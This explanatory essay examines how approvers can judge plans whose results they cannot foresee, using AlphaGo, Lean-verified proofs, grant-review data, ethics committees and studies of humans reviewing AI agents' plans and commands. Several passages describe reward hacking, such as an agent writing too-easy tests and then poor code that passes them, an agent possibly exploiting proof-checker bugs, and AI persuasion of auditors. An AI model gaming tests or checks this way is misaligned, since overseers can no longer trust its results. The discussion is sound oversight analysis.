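# How to approve plans whose outcomes the approver cannot foresee

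## What is being approved when nobody can predict the result

Many institutions approve plans without knowing how they will turn out. An ethics committee that permits the first human trial of a drug does not know what the drug will do in people, which is what the trial is meant to find out. Grant panels fund research without knowing what it will find, and engineering reviewers sign off on designs that no one has built. The approver (the person, committee or system whose consent a plan needs before it proceeds) relies on proxies, which are things it can check now in place of the outcome. Some proxies have a long record with human proposers, but it is less clear how well they work with an AI agent, an AI system that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with tools such as code, files and websites. An agent may propose a novel strategy, which is a course of action whose consequences the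 approver has no experience of and cannot work out in advance.

The best-known novel strategy is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators thought Move 37 of the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win, and experts came to call the move brilliant.

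A reviewer with a veto over AlphaGo's move 37 in Game 2 against Lee Sedol could have said beforehand that the move was legal and very odd. An exhibit by Google Arts & Culture includes the remark that it went against all conventional teaching, and Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. But that figure measures how closely the move resembles human play, not how good it was. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in Game 4, the one game Lee won.

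The score would not have helped the reviewer much either. Commentators could not tell who was ahead, and AlphaGo was maximising its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty, so some of its moves would look slack to anyone counting points. The reviewer's best evidence was probably AlphaGo's record. It had beaten the European champion 5–0 and had just won the first game, but its record would also have supported approving the moves with which it lost Game 4.

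So a careful expert might well have vetoed Move 37. The veto would have been a false alarm, a check that fires when there is no harm. (A miss is a check that stays silent when there is harm.)

### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody can predict the result" covers at least three situations. In the first, people know the odds. A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but it knows the chance of each slot, so it can price a bet and limit its size. In the second, people can list the possible outcomes but don't know their odds. When Move 37 was played, the Go game would end in a win or a loss, but nobody had a record of similar moves from which to count how often they win. Economists often call the first situation risk and the second uncertainty.

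Some outcomes are ones that nobody has thought of. When manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, the gases seemed safer than earlier refrigerants because they did not burn or poison people. Nobody had considered damage to the ozone layer, even as an unlikely event, until chemists worked out in 1974 that the gases could cause it.

An approver in any of these positions may still be able to limit the harm by restricting how much money, time or machinery an action can use and how many people it can affect. The approver can set these limits without predicting what the action will do. In the case of refrigerants, a rule against flammable gases protects people only from fire, while a ceiling on the tonnage released would also have capped the damage to the ozone layer, even if the person who set it had never heard of the ozone layer. The rules of Go already impose such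 a limit. AlphaGo could only put one stone on one empty point, and the worst that could follow was a lost game, so approving Move 37 would have been reasonable even for someone who thought it was a blunder.

Capping harm requires some knowledge of how far an action reaches. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that control depends on either clearly predefined limits or immediate human judgement, and that nobody can design controls to limit failures where the context changes or the scope of action is unconstrained. This is somewhat overstated, since even a crude spending cap limits some harm, though it does little to limit what an agent can do by email.

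### Results that someone can check before use

For some plans, the approver doesn't need to foresee the result, because it is something anyone can inspect before relying on it. Two examples come from mathematics in 2026.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates to 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if a quantity computed from the map, called the Jacobian determinant, is a nonzero constant, then every input can be recovered from its output. In July 2026, work by the AI model Claude Fable led to a counterexample in three variables. Checking it takes minutes. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the input can't be recovered from the output. A reader can check by hand that the map's last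 component, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second point.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao judged a brute-force search highly unlikely to find the map. He counted 1,299 equations that had to hold at once, against 120 adjustable coefficients in a general map component of that degree. Checking the map did not depend on how it was found. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the example with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

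The second example is much harder to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it is almost unreadable by humans. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026), is a readable guide, but its draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

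By then the question of correctness was closed. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which sits in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
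- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last of these is surprisingly quick. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded one checker finishing in 3 minutes 15 seconds on a large machine and another in just under 28 minutes.

This required care about what the check covers, but no view on whether Claude's approach was promising. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. The code still compiles because it only states the theorem and does not prove it. The same post examines OpenAI's release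 of 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of which came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but an approver who assumed that every paper with Lean code had its main theorem proved in Lean would have been wrong about those papers.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37 moment. The comparison seems fair as a measure of what AI can do, but the two cases are nearly opposite for an approver. Mathematicians could test the proof before building anything on it, whereas the only way to find out whether Move 37 worked was to play it and then another hundred moves.

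Most plans that trouble approvers are like Move 37. Someone has to act before anyone can learn how a drug affects its first patients, how a new policy affects a town, or how a changed setting affects a live payment system. Software is partly an exception. Manheim and Homewood note that people can test an AI system's code changes, or even prove things about them, but that watching the changes in real time is not meaningful oversight, because even the developers of a complex system often don't understand what a change will do to it.

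### How AI agents act and learn

An AI agent given a goal, such as cutting a company's bill for rented servers, drafts a plan. It then takes an action, observes the result, and revises the plan, perhaps hundreds of times. For example, it might switch off a server that looks idle and learn only from the resulting error message that the payroll system used that server every Friday. Someone who approved the plan at the start approved a first draft, and the agent's later actions can differ greatly from it.

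Much of an agent's skill can come from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour towards whatever earns a higher score, called the reward. Google DeepMind says that AlphaGo, for example, first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, then played against versions of itself and learned from its mistakes. According to Hassabis, it played hundreds of thousands of these games against itself, and the training reinforced the strategies that won.

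Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus the rewards expected to follow, and designers often shrink later rewards by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for a little over a third of its value. A Go stone whose benefit comes a hundred moves later can therefore get credit without anyone, including the designer, understanding why it works. This process readily produces strategies that no human has tried.

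Bad plans can also have results that the approver did not foresee. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. For example, chatbots trained on human ratings can learn to tell users what they want to hear. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. An agent might write tests that are correct but far too easy, then write poor code that passes them. Someone who reviewed the tests and the code separately could find each acceptable.

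When an agent makes a baffling move, its strategy may therefore be good and new to humans, or it may be bad and score well only because the reward is wrong in unfamiliar situations. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people cannot generally count on noticing that they are in this position, or on telling which explanation is right. Move 37 is a poor guide here because winning at Go has an exact definition, which ruled out an incorrect reward.

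### The proxies, and four questions to ask of them

When approvers cannot predict a plan's result, they can use several proxies. The oldest is to judge whether the proposal's reasoning holds up and the proposer seems able to do the work. Process checks test how the work is done, such as its method, records and consent, rather than what it produces. A pre-approved boundary is a written limit within which the proposer may make changes without asking again. Reversibility is how fully and easily someone can restore the earlier state. In a staged commitment, the approver approves one limited step at a time, each depending on evidence from the last. A tripwire is a condition, fixed in advance, that halts the work or sends it back for review. For AI systems, the training method MONA acts earlier by removing the incentive for multi-step plans that the overseer cannot follow.

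People developed most of these proxies with human proposers in mind. Four questions help to test whether a proxy transfers, meaning that it still works when the proposer is an AI agent.

1. Does the proxy secretly need a forecast? A rule that says "approve if the likely benefits exceed the likely harms" plainly does. Others hide it better: whoever calls a step reversible is predicting that the restoration will work. The Lean checks pass, since they involve no view of the future.

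2. Can the proposer influence the check? Alpöge's proof stands up well on this point. The statement came from a library that other people maintain, and the proof checkers ran on an inert export, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. Such precautions have a reason. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts a worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small trusted component that checks every proof, and skip the labour of proving anything. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The bugs were real, though, and AI models had become very good at finding them. Human applicants flatter grant panels too, but few of them can search the panel for defects.

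3. Does evidence arrive before harm builds up? Move 37 took about a hundred moves to prove itself, which was fine, because nothing was piling up in the meantime. Manheim and Homewood hold that live oversight is possible only where the supervisor can step in before the damage appears. A car's fuel-injection system already runs too fast for that.

4. Does the approver have the time and skill to use it? When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The check went ahead on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on loan from Anthropic, the proposer. Skill is harder to borrow. As Manheim and Homewood observe, a further review can catch a reviewer's slips, but it cannot make up for a lack of the understanding needed to recognise a given type of failure.

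## How well reviewers judge a proposal before work begins

Grant panels offer some of the best evidence on whether skilled people can judge a plan by reading it. Unlike most approvers, they score proposals before work starts, and the projects they fund produce papers and patents that can be counted later.

Most funders review proposals in a similar way. A researcher submits a proposal with aims, a method and a budget. Several experts read it separately and score it on criteria such as the quality of the idea, its likely impact and the team's ability to carry it out. Many panels then meet to discuss the proposals, and members can revise their scores. Staff average the scores, rank the proposals and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Scoring "likely impact" seems to require a forecast, but reviewers don't have to write one down.

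### How far reviewers agree

If a proposal's mark depends mostly on who reviewed it, the mark carries little information about the proposal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, gathered 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers gave marks from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). In the roughly 89,000 reviews complete enough to analyse, marks differed from the mean for the same application by an average of 0.57 points. Because marks bunch around 5, half a point can move an application a long way up or down the ranking.

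The intraclass correlation takes this bunching into account. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. If σ²ₐ is the variance between applications and σ²ₑ is the variance of reviewers' scores for the same application, then

ρ = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ)

A value of 1 means that reviewers of the same application always agree, and 0 means that knowing which application someone read doesn't help predict the score. Researchers commonly call 0.75 good. For a single review, the four Norwegian funders had values between 0.18 and 0.29, so more than 70% of the variation in scores came from something other than the application.

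Averaging several reviews helps because the reviewers' idiosyncrasies partly cancel out. With k independent reviews, σ²ₐ stays the same and σ²ₑ shrinks to σ²ₑ/k. Putting that into the definition gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Solving for k shows how many reviewers a panel needs to reach a given reliability:

k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R))

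At the Kavli Trust, one of the four funders, ρ is 0.26. The trust would need nine reviewers to reach 0.75, since (0.75 × 0.74) / (0.26 × 0.25) = 8.5. It used between four and five.

| Funder | Reliability of one review | Average number of reviews | Reliability of the average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
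| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

Most of the variation in disagreement between reviewers depends on the particular pairing of reviewer and application. Reviewers' stable habits, such as marking harshly or leniently, account for only 3.1% of it, and Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that correcting every score for the reviewer's usual severity would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Two reviewers who give similar marks on average can still judge the same methods section differently, so a funder can't fix the disagreement by replacing its strictest reviewers.

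Hand-picked specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted they would agree more. The specialists may have noticed more points on which informed people differ, or they may have received the hardest applications. Reviewers with a duty to study an application in depth disagreed roughly 6% less.

A low intraclass correlation means that another set of reviewers would often have funded different projects, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability of the four, even though its reviewers' scores differed by the fewest points. Its applications all received similar marks, so there was little variation between them for reviewers to detect.

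These figures come from individual reviews. Panels that meet may do better, though the evidence on this is not very encouraging. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* that discussion is associated with more agreement within a panel and less agreement between panels. When panels discuss proposals, an applicant's outcome may therefore depend more on which panel reviews the application.

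### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong, so checking their judgment requires comparing their scores with how the projects turned out. The largest such comparisons use grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. NIH converts a panel's average score into a percentile, where 0 is best.

A 2015 analysis covered more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. As Gigerenzer and colleagues summarise it, grants with a review score one standard deviation worse produced 15% fewer citations on average, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer later patents. The association remained after the analysis controlled for applicants' earlier publications and grants, so the panels were not just rewarding well-known applicants.

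A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. When one grant is picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better percentile about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants at the second percentile or better clearly stood out in productivity. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 334 produced no citations.

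Both analyses can be right. The first compares averages over thousands of grants, while the second mostly tests whether reviewers can tell one good application from another. Citations vary so much from grant to grant that a 15% difference in the average is barely noticeable when comparing two of them. A large funder should still want that 15%, but it is much less useful to an approver deciding on a single plan. Removing the weaker grants also removed some of the differences in quality that reviewers are good at seeing, though it is fair to ask how well they make the choices NIH actually faces.

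Neither analysis could follow the proposals that NIH refused, because unfunded projects usually produce nothing to count. This leaves a large gap in the evidence on approval. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell a sound application from one with serious flaws. If so, reviewers are better at spotting seriously flawed plans than at choosing between good ones, which is somewhat reassuring for an approver who only has to say yes or no. But reviewers learn to recognize serious flaws from plans they have seen before, so they may miss flaws in unfamiliar ones.

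Reviewers also seem to rate unfamiliar plans lower. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Without random assignment, a funder might send its most unusual proposals to its harshest reviewers. An earlier version of the work, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), found that a proposal one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this penalty.

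A drop of 4.5 points, though not enormous, would leave a proposal at the 8th percentile unfunded at some NIH institutes, which have funded only about the top tenth of applications in recent years.

Averaging reviewers' scores may make matters worse. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, while agencies typically decide on a simple average. On a five-point scale, a proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 averages 3.7 and loses to one with three 4s. AlphaGo's Move 37 would probably have fared badly whether proposals were ranked by average or by highest score, since it might not have received a 5 from anyone.

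### Letting one person decide

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency that funds risky energy research, collects reviews from outside experts but does not have to follow them. A program director, a technical expert on a three-year appointment, recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. The appointment is deliberately short, because a director who can't make a career at the agency has little reason to avoid risky projects. ARPA-E also manages projects closely and can end them early, which limits the money it spends on bad choices.

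Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and worked out which ones a conventional panel would have funded. If a director funded nine proposals in a program, the hypothetical panel would have funded the nine with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded by the panel. The share is 47% if the panel ranks proposals by their highest score instead.

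Directors were more likely to select proposals that reviewers scored highly, by 19 percentage points for each extra point of average score on a scale of 1 to 5. Among proposals with the same average, those that divided the reviewers were more likely to be selected. Having a champion, meaning at least one reviewer who gave a high score, seems to have been the important factor. Once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for the highest score, the lowest made no clear difference. When they left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the link between disagreement and selection was no longer statistically significant, while the link with the highest score grew stronger. The word "creative" in reviewers' comments also predicted selection among proposals with equal averages, though it appeared in only 2% of reviews.

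In the short term, the low-scoring projects were about as likely as the others to lead to a publication, a patent application or some contact with the market, such as private investment. But projects with a very low score from at least one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application.

The finding of "no worse" is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only 165 projects. For patent applications, the margin of error in the comparison by average score runs from about 20 percentage points worse to 25 points better. The oldest projects had started only six years before the data ended, and the agency hopes for a few enormous successes decades later. Nobody could observe what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies. The study shows that directors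 used their freedom without obvious early harm to results, but it can't show that they chose better than a panel would have.

An older study seems to contradict the idea that disagreement among reviewers is a good sign. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) followed 227 grants reviewed through the American Institute of Biological Sciences, typically by ten reviewers each. Grants with better average scores went on to receive more citations, and those with the best scores received about twice the normal number for their field and year. How much the reviewers disagreed made no detectable difference to citations.

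But the two studies looked at different kinds of disagreement. As Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, the institute's applicants had an 11% success rate and needed a good average, so a proposal with one enthusiast and several sceptics was almost never funded. Disagreement among their 227 grants usually meant that one reviewer disliked a proposal that the rest admired. ARPA-E's directors were selecting the kind of proposal that is missing from this sample. Nobody has yet shown that such proposals are worth the risk, and the study of 227 grants is only weak evidence that they aren't.

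It makes sense for a research funder to approve a proposal because one reviewer champions it, since the funder can lose roughly the grant at most and the gain could be huge. The same rule would be reckless for approving an agent's change to a live payment system, where one competent objection should probably outweigh two enthusiastic endorsements unless something else limits the damage.

### Judging the proposer instead of the proposal

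If nobody can tell which project will work, a funder can pick people with a good record and let them choose their projects. Project grants can penalize researchers who explore without a fixed direction. *Funding Breakthrough Research at the NIH* (Azoulay, 2015), a teaching case, describes meandering exploration as risky for any scientist in that system and close to career suicide for one without tenure.

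*Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, is the best-known evidence for the alternative. It compares scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute is a private funder that backs people, gives them great freedom and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. This result is a good argument for freedom and patience, but it is less useful as a test of track record because both groups had excellent records. The difference came from how their funders treated them afterwards, or from qualities that the institute saw but the comparison did not account for.

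Track records also partly reflect earlier approvals. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a funding competition in which applicants just above the cut-off later gathered more than twice as much money as those just below it, although the two groups can hardly have differed much in ability. Judging people also allows prejudice to affect decisions. When reviewers at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research focused on the scientist, 13.9% of men's applications succeeded, compared with 9.2% of women's. Success rates for men and women did not differ significantly when reviewers focused on the proposed science. ARPA-E's directors appear to have given track records little weight, since reviewers' scores for qualifications were almost unrelated to selection.

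An AI agent can build up a record far faster than a scientist can, so reviewers can have better evidence about it than about any human applicant. A company might run the agent on a thousand test tasks in a week and count the failures. If there are none, then by a common rule of thumb the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

The rule assumes that the next task comes from the same pool as the first thousand, and a novel strategy doesn't. Suppose an agent has tidied a thousand storage folders without losing a file and now proposes to merge two customer databases by an untried method. Its record is good evidence that it can follow instructions and handle files, but very little evidence about whether the merge will corrupt the billing records three weeks later. AlphaGo's record was more informative because every move belonged to the same game and led to a result anyone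 could score.

Approvers have far less experience of how AI agents fail at unfamiliar tasks than of how people do. They have spent their lives watching people attempt things beyond their ability, and a surgeon or an engineer who does so risks losing a licence and a reputation. An agent may also change from one month to the next, since a company can replace the underlying model and keep the product's name. If thousands of copies share a flaw, they can all make the same mistake on the same day.

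A record of test scores can also mislead, because reward hacking earns high scores too. An agent that games its tests may have a better record than one that does the work honestly, so someone has to check how the agent got its results before an approver can rely much on the record.

### People reviewing agents' plans and commands

Research on how people review agents' plans is newer and more limited than research on grant review. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card, booking a flight and arranging a television repair. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both and some could do neither. The agent's plan was correct for three of the tasks and flawed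 for the other three.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% of participants trusted the flawed plans, depending on the group and the task, and 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have been right half the time, and these two groups were right 50% and 51% of the time.

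One of the flaws was easy to miss. The user wanted two currency transactions, and the plan put both into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it would skip one of the transactions without warning. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan looked fine to anyone who forgot it. That makes the trap slightly artificial, but one would expect agents in real systems to also produce plans that make sense in English and fail because of a technical detail.

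Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered their average quality. Editing improved the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but it made all three correct plans worse. A correct plan did not guarantee a correct result. The agent's plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but with no human involvement in planning or execution, only 6% of runs ended in the right result, because the agent kept choosing an itinerary that did not match the request. When participants could step in during execution, the share rose to 23%.

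He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind those of late 2026, and paid bonuses of only five pence for a good plan or a correct result. Newer agents make fewer crude mistakes, but people won't necessarily catch the remaining ones more often, because those are likely to be harder to see.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study, in which 30 people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. When participants could ask the AI to revise its plan from a chosen step onwards, their trust tended to rise and their accuracy tended to fall. Neither change was statistically significant, so this is a hint at most. Explanations did improve accuracy, but they stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. A reviewer of a novel strategy can't get such help, because nobody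 yet knows whether the strategy will work.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask users to approve a plan and can also ask permission before each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans and only 3% of the permission prompts. The difference is probably partly because users examine plans more closely than commands. But most commands are harmless, and rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a different one. We can't tell from rejection rates alone whether users reject the right things.

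Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused. An automated check, a separate program that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

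One reason to use both a person and a program is that the person may catch what the program misses. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. All the other numbers can be calculated from these two.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
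| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the program and the human reviewers would have stopped 943 commands: 937 caught by the program and 6 that only people caught. Adding a human to the automated check therefore raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people were just as likely to catch the commands that the program missed as any others, they should have caught 13.6% of those 116 commands, or about 16, rather than 6. The commands that the program missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

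These results call for some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product while announcing that it would become the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate from this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

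The experiment's biggest limitation is that these commands were recognisably dangerous. The testers failed largely because their attention lapsed, which isn't a problem for a program. In a novel strategy, each command may look harmless even to a fresh and careful reader, and perhaps to the automated check as well. The 89% figure doesn't show that the check could recognise a new kind of harmful plan. If anything, the result is a reason to focus limited human attention on a few decisions about the whole plan, before reviewers tire.

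### When the agent argues its own case

A reviewer considering a plan will probably ask the agent to explain it. Grant applicants also explain their plans, and good writers have always had an edge. That edge may now be much larger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

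In a fourth experiment, which involved real money, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence in the pound, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it, and its count of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or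 made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues list AI auditors among the people a misaligned system might persuade, but their experiments did not test this. The participants were members of the public talking about British politics, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. An expert reviewer should be harder to persuade, although knowledge of the issue only reduced the AI's advantage over human persuaders from 7.0 points to 5.4. Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months, which is too late to help an approver, who usually has to decide the same day.

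If an agent can make a convincing case for any plan, a reviewer's being convinced is no longer evidence that the plan is good, even if the agent is honest. In a hypothetical case, half of an agent's plans are sound, and a reviewer working from the plan alone approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. Three in four approved plans are then sound. If the agent argues for every plan and approvals rise to 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones, only 54% of approved plans are sound. That is hardly better than approving everything, yet the reviewer feels more confident than before.

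As a precaution, reviewers can judge the plan before hearing the case for it, then check a few of the agent's claims against another source instead of weighing all of them. Limiting the length and speed of the agent's replies should also help, but it would only reduce the agent's persuasiveness to that of the coached debaters. Those debaters still shifted opinion by almost ten points, and very few review committees have faced an applicant that persuasive.

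## Checking how the work is done

When a persuasive case for a plan proves little, an approver can look at how the proposer will do the work. Research ethics committees have done this for decades. Before researchers experiment on people, a committee of scientists, clinicians and lay members reads the protocol, which sets out the method, the known risks and the arrangements for participants. The committee can check whether participants will get an honest account of the trial, even though it can't know whether a new drug will work.

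### What an ethics committee can check

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Ibo van de Poel, 2015) sorts the rules in three codes for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments of the Second World War; the Declaration of Helsinki, which covers medical research worldwide; and the Common Rule, a set of US federal regulations. Six of the checks that committees draw from such codes matter most when nobody knows what the result will be.

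| Check | What the committee looks at | Does it need a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific justification | Whether the method could answer the question, and whether a safer method could too | Hardly. A sound method is useful whatever the answer is |
| Minimised risk | Whether the protocol avoids unnecessary hazards and includes precautions | Partly. People can only remove hazards they have thought of |
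| Consent | What participants learn, and whether they agree freely | Partly. The list of risks they read is a forecast |
| Competence | The researchers' training and experience | No |
| Right to withdraw | Whether participants can leave at any time | No, though leaving only helps if it ends the exposure |
| Reporting | Whether researchers will report serious adverse events and seek approval for amendments | No |

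All three codes also require the expected benefits to justify the risks, and judging that requires a forecast. Van de Poel leaves this requirement out of a framework for new technologies because weighing benefits against risks takes fairly accurate knowledge of both. The framework instead requires only a reasonable expectation of some social benefit.

A competent team with honest consent forms and a good reporting system can still test a drug that injures someone. Checks that don't require a forecast mainly make it more likely that someone notices the harm early and that participants can withdraw. Committees therefore often combine them with other safeguards, such as raising the dose in small steps.

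These checks also need people who understand the research. In *A situation analysis of competences of research ethics committee members*, Ainembabazi, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2021) surveyed six committees in Uganda, and 55 of the 97 members responded. Only 10.9% felt competent to review studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, and 21.8% felt competent to review studies of new technology and digital health. The highest figure for any unusual design was 52.7%. These are self-ratings from a small sample, but Ainembabazi and colleagues' worry that members who lack expertise may defer to the one expert in the room applies more widely. The committee's approval may then reflect only that expert's opinion.

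### Predicting the risks, or planning for changes

Even when a committee is checking how the work will be done, it can end up demanding a forecast. *Reconsidering 'ethics' and 'quality' in healthcare research* (Stevenson, Gibson and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to study how people make decisions in a British accident and emergency department. The researchers wanted to observe the department, film consultations and interview junior doctors. They planned to decide on the spot, with a senior clinician, which patients to approach.

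The committee rejected this and demanded that the researchers predict the risks, so that it could rule on them in advance. They had to list medical grounds for exclusion. The list excluded a wide range of patients, although the researchers had already planned to exclude anyone who could not consent. It also prevented them from finding out whether decisions work differently for some of those patients.

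Committee members treated any risk that the researchers had not predicted as a sign of poor research. They also required individual written consent for each observation, so the researchers cut back their general observation of the department and concentrated on junior doctors. By the time the committee approved the study, the review had used up the entire initial budget.

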